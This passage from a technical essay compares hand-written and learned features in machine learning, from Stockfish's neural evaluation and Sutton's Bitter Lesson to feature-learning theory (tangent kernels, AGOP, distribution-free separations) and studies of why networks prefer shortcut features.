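The Stockfish developers then ran a much cleaner test on their own program. In August 2020 they added a small neural network that could score positions in place of the old function, and left the search unchanged. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network version was 93 Elo points stronger over 60,000 fast games and 89 points stronger over 40,000 slower ones. The network was designed so that a typical move changes only part of its calculation, which lets it run quickly on ordinary processors. Version 12, released in September, switched the network on by default. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* puts version 12's total gain over version 11 at about 130 points.

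The gap later widened. Pohl (2025), in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, tested Stockfish 16 with its network and with its hand-written evaluation, and rated the network version 295 points higher. Another forum member objected that developers had spent years tuning the search to suit the network. Pohl's rating list supports this objection. Stockfish 16 with the hand-written evaluation is rated only 14 points above the last Stockfish built around that kind of evaluation, so later improvements to the search had hardly helped the old features. The 295 points therefore reflect both a better network and a search adapted to it.

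The developers deleted the hand-written function in July 2023. It made up roughly a quarter of the program's code, and removing it weakened the program by about 2 points. They had kept it through five releases partly because they hoped it would suggest new inputs for the network, but NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation* records that this idea "did not materialize". They still thought it was probably the best function of its kind. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without it, was up to 27 points stronger than version 16.

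### The Bitter Lesson

Before Stockfish changed its evaluation function, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had already drawn a general conclusion from episodes like these. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed. This makes building human knowledge into a program look like the best way to improve it. Doing so helps at first, and researchers enjoy it, but progress levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning, the two general methods that can make use of ever more computation. Sutton uses chess, Go, speech and vision as examples, and concludes that researchers should build in methods for discovering things rather than what people have already discovered.

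The vision results fit this account well, but Sutton's chess example is weaker evidence about features. He says massive search beat human knowledge when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. But Silver and colleagues describe Deep Blue as having much the same design as Stockfish, whose search relied on features that grandmasters had helped to write. The clearer evidence against hand-written features in chess came in 2020, a year after Sutton's essay.

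In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Brooks replied that people had moved their knowledge to other parts of the system. Engineers designed the convolution so that a network could recognize an object anywhere in the picture, and they choose an architecture for most new problems. They also collect the training examples and put what they want the system to learn into the labels. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out of the comparison. He also objects to the cost of the computation, and argues that the systems still lack some built-in knowledge. One network read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit, a mistake he thinks no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red.

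The 2012 network shows how much convolution reduces the number of weights. Each of the 96 filters in its first layer has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, for a total of 34,848. If each of the layer's 290,400 outputs had a separate weight for each of the 150,528 input values, the layer would need about 44 billion weights, more than anyone could have trained in 2012.

Brooks is right that people still did much of the design, and Sutton himself mentions that modern networks keep convolution. They disagree about how much that matters. Convolution shares weights across positions, which is an assumption about pictures in general and suits a detector for grass as well as one for cows. Evaluation terms for king safety, or the HOG rule that hue is irrelevant, were much more specific about what mattered for the task. Engineers largely stopped writing such specific assumptions into the code.

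### What people still design at the input

Hand-written features have since returned to Stockfish as inputs to its network. In November 2025 the developers added features called threat inputs, which sscg13 (2025) describes in *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*. Each one represents a pair of pieces in which the first attacks the square of the second, such as a white knight on f3 and a black pawn on e5. The positions of the pieces already determine these attacks, but the network no longer has to compute them. The change took more than half a year of work and over 11,000 messages in one discussion thread, and gained about 14 points in a test on ARM processors.

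Stockfish 18 brought threat inputs to ordinary users in 2026. Later that year, Stockfish 19 removed the redundant ones and added features for pairs of pawns. These gains show that a person's choice of inputs can still help a small network that must score positions very quickly, though Sutton could reply that he expects such gains in the short term.

Many speech models still start from a spectrogram, a table of how much energy a recording has in each frequency band at each moment. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, uses 80 bands on the mel scale and takes a new 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds. These are essentially the steps that Davis and Mermelstein used, without the final cosine step. Networks can also learn this stage, as Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 did in 2020 by passing the raw waveform through convolutional layers. After it had trained on 53,000 hours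 of speech without transcripts, ten minutes of transcribed speech were enough to reduce its word error rate to 4.8% on clear recordings of audiobooks.

Language models usually receive text through a tokeniser, a program that splits it into pieces called tokens and replaces each with a number. The common byte-pair method begins with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. If "t" and "h" occur together most often, "th" becomes a token, and a later merge may produce "the". Merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose, often 100,000 tokens or more. As with visual words, an algorithm fits the tokens to data, but it does not optimise them for the final model's predictions.

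Researchers have tried to do without tokenisers. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (2024) groups bytes into patches of varying length, starting a new patch where the next byte is hard for a small separate model to predict. At up to 8 billion parameters, it matched comparable models with tokenisers for the same training computation. H-Net (2025) learns where to divide the text as part of its main training. In smaller tests, it outperformed a token-based model given the same data and computation, and a version with two levels of grouping matched a token-based model twice its size.

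Even the input to these models reflects human design choices. Their bytes follow UTF-8, an encoding designed in the 1990s that uses one byte for an English letter and three for most Chinese characters.

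## What can learned features do that fixed ones cannot?

Contests such as ImageNet compare whole systems, so they show only roughly how much a model gains by learning φ. An artificial problem isolates that gain. The input x is a list of d = 100 signs, each +1 or −1 at random. The label is the product of the first two, x₁·x₂, so it is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. The other 98 signs are irrelevant, but the learner is not told which signs matter.

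A linear rule on the raw input cannot exceed 50% accuracy, whatever its weights. Flipping every sign in x flips the weighted sum w · x but leaves the label the same, so the rule gets at most one of x and −x right. Adding a constant helps a little, since the rule x₁ + x₂ − 1 gets three of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ right. No linear rule gets all four, because its scores for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) have the same total as its scores for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), but to match the labels, one total would have to be positive and the other negative.

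### Four units or 4,950 features

A fixed feature map can solve the problem by listing the product of every pair of inputs. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and training only has to give x₁·x₂ the weight 1 and the others 0. An engineer who knew which pair mattered could write just that one feature. Otherwise the list has to cover every pair, and no shorter list can reproduce all the products exactly, because they are uncorrelated with one another. If the label were a product of four inputs, the list would need 3,921,225 entries.

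A network can manage with four hidden units of the most common kind, the ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Two ReLUs make an absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), and

x₁·x₂ = (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|) / 2

| x₁, x₂ | ReLU(x₁+x₂) | ReLU(−x₁−x₂) | ReLU(x₁−x₂) | ReLU(x₂−x₁) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
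| +1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| −1, +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The output adds the first two units with weight ½ and the other two with weight −½. The network has 404 weights, and the same four units could compute any of the 4,950 products if their hidden weights were set for a different pair of inputs.

### How the gradient finds the right pair

Training has to discover those hidden weights. Write the network as f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ · x), where wⱼ holds the hidden weights of unit j and aⱼ is its output weight. By the chain rule, a hidden weight affects the loss only through its unit's output, and only on inputs where the unit is active (has a positive weighted sum). Early in training, when the outputs are near zero, a gradient step changes the weight of unit j on input i in proportion to

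aⱼ · average of (y · xᵢ · activeⱼ(x))

Here y is the label, and activeⱼ(x) is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not.

No single sign correlates with the label over all inputs, but each unit is active on only about half of them, and a small correlation appears within that half. Take a unit whose starting weights are all equal and positive, so that it is active when the input has more pluses than minuses. For i = 1, y·x₁ is x₁·x₂·x₁, which equals x₂, so the average measures how much more often x₂ is +1 than −1 when pluses are in the majority. It is +1 slightly more often because x₂ is one of the 100 signs counted, and the average is 0.040. For an irrelevant input such as x₃, the product is x₁·x₂·x₃ and its average is −0.0004. The step therefore moves each of the two relevant weights 99 times as far as any of the others.

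If the step is large compared with the starting weights, the unit then computes roughly ReLU(x₁ + x₂) or ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), depending on the sign of aⱼ. Units with different starting signs move towards x₁ − x₂ or x₂ − x₁. Retraining the output weights can then combine the units as in the table.

The calculation assumes enough data. With 100 training examples, sampling noise in each average is about 0.07, which hides a signal of 0.040, but with 10,000 examples the noise falls to about 0.007. The signal also shrinks quickly as the target depends on more inputs. For a product of four inputs, the signal for the same unit's relevant weights would be only 0.0004, and separating it from noise in a single step would take millions of examples.

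### Lazy and feature-learning regimes

A network can sometimes fit its training data while its hidden weights barely move. Suppose it has m hidden units and divides their summed output by √m, a common convention. If each unit changes by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, the m changes add up to m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1, enough to alter the prediction completely. With a million units, each one needs to change by only about a thousandth.

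When the parameters θ stay that close to their random starting values θ₀, a straight-line approximation describes the whole of training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

The symbol ∇f is the list of slopes of the output, one for each parameter. Apart from the starting output, the expression is w · φ(x) again, with φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀). The feature map is random rather than hand-written, but training doesn't change it. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) describe in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* how training becomes equivalent to a kernel method as the width goes to infinity. A kernel method predicts by comparing a new input with every training example using a fixed measure of similarity, in this case the neural tangent kernel. Researchers call this the lazy regime. In the feature-learning or "rich" regime, the internal representations adapt to the task, and the effective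 kernel changes with them.

Whether a very wide network's features change during training depends on how the size of its starting weights, its learning rate and its width m relate to one another. Dividing the sum of the units' outputs by m instead of √m, with a learning rate to match, means each unit must move substantially before the network's output can change much, so the features change. Multiplying the output by a large constant keeps the features nearly fixed, because tiny movements are then enough to change the output.

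The lazy regime is a handicap on the product problem. A kernel method's prediction is a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training example, and the labels affect only the weights. Because the 4,950 products are uncorrelated, n functions can explain, on average, at most n/4,950 of a product's variance. A very wide network with random weights treats all pairs of inputs alike before training, so this average limit applies to x₁·x₂. With 500 examples, a lazy network can therefore explain at most about a tenth of the variance of x₁·x₂.

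The tangent kernel still matters when features change. Malach, Kamath and colleagues proved in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) that, under certain conditions, gradient descent reaches a small error only if a related tangent kernel does at least somewhat better than random guessing. In the product problem, the small value of 0.040 gives gradient descent that initial advantage.

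St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) think the division into two regimes may be too simple, in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*. In their experiments with wide networks, the change in each hidden unit shrank towards zero as the width grew, but the combined change across the layer did not. They also proved that the last hidden layer of an infinitely wide network does not stay constant. A layer's features can therefore change during training even when each unit hardly changes.

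### Which directions a layer comes to weight

The product problem is simple enough to calculate by hand. For networks in general, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a formula for what a trained layer emphasises. It relies on the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

AGOP = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ, summed over the n training inputs

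This time ∇f holds the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs. Each entry of the AGOP is the average product of two slopes, so the diagonal shows how sensitive the prediction is to each input. The Deep Neural Feature Ansatz is the proposal that WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP, where W is the layer's weight matrix. Later versions allow WᵀW to be proportional to a power of the AGOP instead. An ansatz is a form that researchers assume first and justify afterwards.

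The four-unit network satisfies it. At x₁ = x₂ = +1, only one unit is active, and the output has slope ½ in both x₁ and x₂. Where x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, so do the two slopes. Averaged over the four cases, the AGOP has ¼ in the diagonal entries for x₁ and x₂ and 0 everywhere else. WᵀW has the same pattern, with 4 in place of ¼.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the ansatz on real data by training networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. They initialized the first layer's weights near zero, which leaves less of the random initialization in the trained weights. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. On four tasks using celebrity portraits, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation for the first layer was between 0.970 and 0.998.

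The AGOP can also show that a network relies on an unexpected feature. One network detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but its AGOP highlighted the eyes. Giving every test face the same person's lips lowered its accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the highlighted eye region lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly better than chance. The large drop is unsurprising because those pixels were selected for the network's sensitivity to them, but the small drop is hard to explain if the network was detecting the lipstick itself.

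Radhakrishnan and colleagues then used the formula to give a kernel method learned features. Their recursive feature machine fits a kernel method to the data, computes its AGOP, rescales the inputs by that matrix, and fits again. After a few rounds, inputs that hardly affect the prediction have shrunk towards zero. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) tested the machine on products of signs with 50 inputs. For a product of two inputs, the machine identified the relevant pair from 500 examples. There are 1,225 possible pairs, so with the same 500 examples a fixed kernel could have accounted for at most about 41% of the variance, averaged over all the pairs' products. They used 5,000 examples for products of three and 50,000 for products of four.

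The gain on ordinary tabular data is much smaller. Boix-Adsera and colleagues report an average accuracy across 120 datasets of 85.10% for the recursive feature machine and 83.71% for the same kind of kernel without feature learning. Artificial problems in which only two of 50 inputs are relevant exaggerate the gain a typical user would notice.

Later work has both supported and limited the ansatz. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved it for networks of L layers without ReLUs or other nonlinear steps, if training takes very small steps from suitably matched starting weights. For these networks, the correct power of the AGOP is 1/L. They also found a ReLU network that violates the ansatz. It computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) with one unit per input, so WᵀW has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. But on a quarter of the inputs both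 units are active with slope 1, so the AGOP has off-diagonal entries of ¼ alongside diagonal entries of ½, and no power of that matrix is proportional to WᵀW.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the ansatz with a formula they could prove. Developers often add weight decay to the loss, a penalty λ that pulls every weight towards zero. At the end of training the two forces on W must balance, so λW equals minus the slope of the prediction loss. Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives

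WᵀW = −(1/nλ) · Σ (∇ℓ) hᵀ

Here h is the layer's input for one example, and ∇ℓ contains the slopes of that example's loss with respect to h. Weight decay shrinks a weight toward zero unless training on the data keeps counteracting it. In five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, this formula generally matched the weights better than the AGOP did, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed cases where the AGOP is almost unrelated to the weights. The ansatz now looks like a good approximation to the balance between training and decay, but it has known failures.

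Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024) showed in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* that the linear version of recursive feature machines generalises a classical statistical algorithm for finding solutions with few nonzero entries. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, a 2025 paper, applies recursive feature machines inside trained AI models to find directions that correspond to concepts.

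### An advantage under any input distribution

The figure of 0.040 depended on the inputs being independent random signs. Other proofs that learned features beat fixed ones also assumed a particular input distribution, such as random signs or bell-shaped noise. Feldman, Kamath and Srebro asked whether the advantage would survive without that assumption in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* (Conference on Learning Theory, 2026). Specifically, they asked whether a linear model on fixed features can learn any class of functions that a network trained by gradient descent can learn under every input distribution.

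A measure called dimension complexity makes the question precise. It is the smallest number of features p for which one fixed map φ works for the whole class, so that every function h in it has the form

h(x) = sign(w · φ(x)) for all inputs x

with its own weights w. The question is then whether the network's running time must always be at least some constant times p.

If the label is the product of some unknown subset of d inputs, a fixed feature map needs a number of features exponential in d. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, learns such labels quickly, and researchers have built contrived networks that simulate it. Those networks would trivially settle whether learned features can do more than fixed ones, so Feldman and colleagues restricted the question to "benign" networks. They strongly believe that ordinary networks trained in the ordinary way cannot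 simulate Gaussian elimination.

*VALG* (2026) reports that AI agents made partial progress on the question in the summer of 2026. *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) then answered a related version for algorithms that can use only approximate averages over the data. Gradient descent also works from averages, but Patel's algorithm was specialised and did not train a network. In October, *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proved that a network can have the advantage under every input distribution.

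Both proofs use the same class of functions. Each function can be thought of as labeling a completed insurance form with m sections of m² yes-or-no questions each (1,000 questions in total when m = 10). Each section has a secret pattern that requires certain answers and ignores the rest, such as "yes to question 4 and no to question 71". The label is +1 if the answers in at least one section match its pattern. Patel used earlier work by Razborov and Sherstov to show that this class has dimension complexity at least 2^(c·m) for some constant c > 0.

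Barzilai's network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit receives the answers from a single section. Its training has two stages:

1. The hidden layer takes a single gradient step. For this step only, the algorithm adds random noise to each unit's bias (a constant in its weighted sum), with fresh noise for every training example. By luck, some units are active on just a few examples, all labelled +1. The step uses only the sign of each slope, so such a unit's weight for a given answer rises by exactly 1 if the answer occurs in any of those examples, and otherwise stays put.
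2. The hidden layer stays fixed while gradient descent trains the output weights, a search that cannot get stuck.

After the first stage, a lucky unit works as a counter. Its weighted sum falls by 1 for each answer on a new form that never occurred in the unit's few examples. If those examples all matched the section's pattern, they contained no answer that breaks it, so every answer on a new form that does break it lowers the sum. The output layer can combine many such counters to approximate the pattern closely.

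Most units are not lucky, so the network has to be very wide. The proof picks a cutoff r, the number of unfamiliar answers up to which the counters must work. A larger cutoff makes suitable groups of examples easier to find, but separating a match from a near miss then takes a more complicated combination of units. Ignoring logarithms, these two demands add m²/r and √r to the logarithm of the width. At r = m^(4/3) both equal m^(2/3), which leads to the bound:

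training time ≤ exp(C · m^(2/3) · log²(m/ε))

C is a constant and ε is the allowed error rate. Since m^(2/3) grows more slowly than m, the number of fixed features eventually exceeds any fixed power of the network's training time.

If C and c are both about 1, m^(2/3) · log² m drops below m only when m reaches tens of millions, and the form would then have more than 10²¹ questions. The theorem shows what is possible in principle and doesn't estimate savings on real tasks. The result also depends on the added noise, and Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary gradient descent could do the same. A person also supplied some knowledge by wiring each unit to one section.

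Barzilai's guarantee requires no assumption about the distribution of inputs, and it holds even for inputs chosen to be difficult. Barzilai sets the step sizes, width and noise from m and ε alone. The result rules out one explanation of the earlier results, that networks outperform fixed features only when the inputs follow a convenient distribution.

Dimension complexity is a strict standard, however, because one map must serve every function in the class without error. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) uses a looser standard. It proves that if gradient descent with limited numerical precision learns a class under every distribution, then a weighted sum of random features can approximate most functions in the class. The number of features needed is at most a polynomial in the size of the training problem. Combined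 with Patel's algorithm, the argument also shows that exp(m^(2/3)) random features, up to constants and logarithms in the exponent, are enough to approximate most of the functions in the insurance forms problem. The polynomial is enormous, with an exponent of 24.01 in one step of the proof, so the result does not offer a practical replacement for networks. But it means that much of Barzilai's gap comes from requiring exact answers for every function, including the hardest.

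### Changed features and good features

Learned features can be better than fixed ones, but they aren't guaranteed to be. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) distinguish the strength of feature learning (how much the representation changes) from its quality, which they measure as the test error of the network's tangent kernel minus the trained network's test error.

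By that measure, the benefit of learning features depends on the task. On "staircase" functions, which add up products that each include more inputs than the last, networks outperformed their kernels by orders of magnitude once they had about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a network and its kernel improved at similar rates up to about 10,000 examples.

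Göring and colleagues then trained networks on shuffled labels, so nothing the networks learned could help on new data. On CIFAR-10, the kernel changed about as much with shuffled labels as with true ones. On a staircase function, it changed more with true labels from about 3,000 examples. But when they multiplied the network's output by 100, this difference disappeared and the test error stayed much the same. A network can therefore change its features a great deal while memorising noise, and the amount of change is a poor guide to how well it will do on new data.

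None of these theorems implies that the learned features are the ones a person would choose, and even the quality measure depends only on test error. In the example with 100 signs, if x₃ agrees with the label in 95% of the training examples, as grass did with cows, the unit with equal positive weights now gets a push of about 0.41 on its weight for x₃ in the first gradient step. That is ten times the push on its weights for x₁ and x₂.

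## Which of several predictive features does a network use?

With x₃ added, the 100-sign problem has two predictive features: the product x₁·x₂, which always gives the correct label, and x₃, which gives the correct label 95% of the time. The first gradient step strongly favours x₃ because x₃ has a correlation of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 with the label, while x₁ and x₂ individually have none.

In the cow and camel photographs, the background was the more accurate cue, so the training data favoured relying on it. Here the data favour x₁·x₂, and the 5% of examples on which x₃ is wrong push the network towards using it. Whether the network learns to use x₁·x₂ depends on how strongly those examples affect the weights once it has learned x₃.

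### How much x₃ leaves to learn

The usual loss for a two-way choice is called the logistic or cross-entropy loss. Under it, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. An untrained network gives each label about 50%, so every example pulls with strength 0.5. Training on x₃ alone would raise its weight to ln 19 = 2.94, the same number as for the grass, and the pulls would then be very unequal:

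| Examples | Share | Pull at the start | Pull once x₃ has weight 2.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ matches the label | 95% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| x₃ contradicts the label | 5% | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The two groups pull the weight of x₃ in opposite directions, and their pulls cancel when the weight reaches 2.94, because 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05 × 0.95. Both groups still pull towards x₁·x₂, but by then their combined pull has dropped from 0.5 to 0.095. If x₃ were wrong in only 0.1% of examples, the combined pull would drop to 0.002.

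### The XOR proof

The product of two signs is a form of XOR ("exclusive or"), the function that indicates whether two inputs differ. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyzed almost exactly this problem throughout training. Their label is −x₁·x₂, but the minus sign doesn't affect the argument. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, and both layers train together by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a fresh random batch of examples. The feature x₃ agrees with the label in the majority group and disagrees with it in the minority group, which makes up a share λ of the data.

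If λ is small enough, accuracy provably approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as the number of inputs d grows. This happens even when the network is trained on roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if x₃ carried no information.

Early in training, the weights for x₃ and for the product both grow by a similar factor at each step, but x₃ starts ahead by a factor of roughly √d. For 100 inputs that factor is 10, which fits the pushes of 0.41 and 0.040 in the first gradient step. Soon the network's answer has the sign of x₃ on almost every input. The majority examples then contribute less and less to the gradient, so the weight on x₃ grows more slowly and the product's weights barely grow.

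The theorem applies only when λ, the minority's share of the data, is much smaller than 1/log d, so that share must shrink towards zero as the number of inputs, d, grows. It does not cover a minority fixed at 5%. For that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation for a single hidden unit. When the minority was large enough, several of the ten units in a simulated network learned the product after about 500 steps, while others kept x₃, so the network held both features in separate units.

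In the simplified calculation, the product's weight grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ). At λ = 5%, the remaining pull is 0.095 and the logarithm is 2.94, so the rate is 0.28. At λ = 0.1%, the rate is 0.014, twenty times slower. A network trained on fresh examples for long enough should therefore learn the product at λ = 5%, though nobody has proved this for a full network.

Batch size may also matter. The proof uses large batches, which differ little from one another. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches favours the correct feature. Smaller batches reduced reliance on colour in their experiments on coloured digits. Their theory assumes that separate subnetworks for the two features already exist early in training.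 LaBonte and Muthukumar saw roughly this in simulations with a larger minority.

### Four accounts of the preference

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why features like x₃ win. They overlap, but each picks out a different property.

| Account | Property that favours a feature | Applied to x₃ and x₁·x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | A simple decision boundary | One straight boundary is enough for x₃, and the product needs at least two pieces |
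| Gradient starvation | Being learned first, which removes the signal for other features | Learning x₃ cuts the pull towards the product by four-fifths |
| Availability | Being large, repeated or easy to extract in the input | x₃ appears in the input as it is, and the product has to be computed |
| Top eigenfunctions | A large eigenvalue in the tangent kernel | A single input has a larger eigenvalue than a product of two |

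### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. If all positive examples lie to the right of some point and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If the labels alternate across seven bands, the boundary needs six pieces.

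One study used datasets with one simple feature and many banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling a feature's values among the examples breaks its link to the label, which tests whether a trained network uses that feature. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them.

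The same thing happened with images. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a photograph of a car or a truck in the bottom half, and each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle. Four standard image networks used only the digit, even though a network trained on the photographs alone could learn to tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy.

In these tests a network loses no accuracy by ignoring the complex features. Shah and colleagues therefore made the simple feature noisy, so that it could predict only 95% of labels, and kept the seven-band features perfect. Networks trained on the seven-band features alone reached 100% on new data. When the noisy feature was included, networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9%, and shuffling the noisy feature dropped them all to about 50%. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not help.

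This result looks worse than the simplified XOR calculation, in which the better rule eventually dominates. Memorisation may be part of the reason. The six networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training examples, so they had fitted most of the exceptions without learning anything that carried over to new exceptions. Once a network has memorised an exception, that exception no longer affects its weight updates. In the XOR model every batch is new, so memorising doesn't help.

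Counting pieces works for artificial data, but nobody knows how many pieces "grass" or "hump" requires. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial images because the field had no general definition of a feature. They define simplicity bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

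### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network uses, and gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" and showed that frequent features can slow the learning of rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues defined it more generally, saying that feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the trained network's response to j. They proved that, for networks in the lazy regime trained with cross-entropy loss, this happens when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled.

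A small change in the data can make a network stop using a feature. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a plane. The classes formed interlocking curves, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, even though this put its boundary very close to the data. Longer training, dropout and weight decay did not restore the curved boundary.

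In one thought experiment, a chess book marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network trained on the book can reach zero loss by learning to read the arrows. Every page still contains information about how to play chess, but once the network can predict every move from the arrows, there is no error left for it to learn chess from.

The paper's image evidence for gradient starvation is mixed. In one test, the digits were red or green, and colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures. The digit's shape matched it in only 75%, because the experimenters had corrupted a quarter of the labels. When they reversed the colours at test time, an ordinary network scored 23.7%. Colour was the better predictor in training, so even the best possible classifier would have followed it, and starvation isn't needed to explain the result.

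Portraits of celebrities make a better test because the label, the person's hair colour, is visible in the picture. The network was right 94.6% of the time overall, but only 40.4% of the time on the rarest group, blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training set. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming very confident, so examples it already classifies correctly continue to change its weights. Accuracy on the rarest group rose to 83.2%, as one would expect if starvation had caused much of the failure.

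### Availability and predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, object that the measure of strength in *Gradient Starvation* mixes predictivity with availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

Scale is one source of availability. If a feature is multiplied by a before it enters the input, the gradient for its weight is a times as large, so each gradient step moves the weight a times as far. The weight's effect on the output is also a times as large, so doubling a quadruples the speed at which the output responds to the feature. Repetition has a similar effect. A colour that fills four times as many pixels has four times as many weights moving together, which gives a pasture an advantage over a distant cow.

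A feature that is learned more slowly can catch up, so learning speed alone need not affect the final model. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each trained model with the statistically best classifier for the same data. One feature was right 90% of the time, and they varied the predictivity and scale of a second. Linear models stayed close to the best classifier, but ReLU networks relied too much on the more available feature, and adding layers made this worse. When the difference in scale was large enough (the ratio was 64 in some tests), networks favoured the larger feature even when it was less predictive.

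The result also held for pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label. An 18-layer image network favoured the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour was the more reliable guide to the label. On photographs of land birds and water birds, another network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and dropping the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds shown in the wrong surroundings.

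Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Each feature has a scale a and a value μ that grows with its predictivity. The network is biased towards the more available feature if that feature also has the larger product a·μ. Accuracies of 85% and 90% correspond to μ = 1.04 and μ = 1.28, so the network favours the less accurate feature if its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. The formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. In the proof, the network's sensitivity to the two features differs only from the ninth derivative onwards.

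### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

The fourth account uses the tangent kernel, the similarity measure that governs training when a network's features barely move. An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs that the network learns at a single rate, set by its eigenvalue. With squared-error loss, the remaining error in a pattern with eigenvalue λᵢ shrinks as

e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the learning rate and t is time. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, the error in the slower pattern is still 63% of its original size when the faster one has fallen to 1%.

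Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked out the eigenvalues for data that fall into clusters, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so a linear network learns the features that identify them first. More surprisingly, the preference can survive after training has finished. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, each at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight for a cluster with share π has the size

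π / (V + π)

V is the average variance within clusters. When V = 0, every cluster gets weight 1, regardless of its share of the data. When V = 0.1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets weight 0.83, and one with 2.5% gets 0.20.

This result is hard to reconcile with two of the other accounts. Hermann and colleagues found linear networks unbiased, but their proof assumed very small variances, and Lim and colleagues point out that real images are much more scattered. Starvation depends on cross-entropy loss, under which examples the network already classifies confidently stop contributing to training, yet the formula above holds for squared error. Lim and colleagues also showed that shortcuts can still dominate when a penalty like the one used for the celebrity portraits limits the network's confidence. Starvation can therefore be a cause without being the only one. The proofs by Lim and colleagues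 cover only linear networks, and they rely on experiments for ReLU networks and ordinary image networks.

### Texture or shape?

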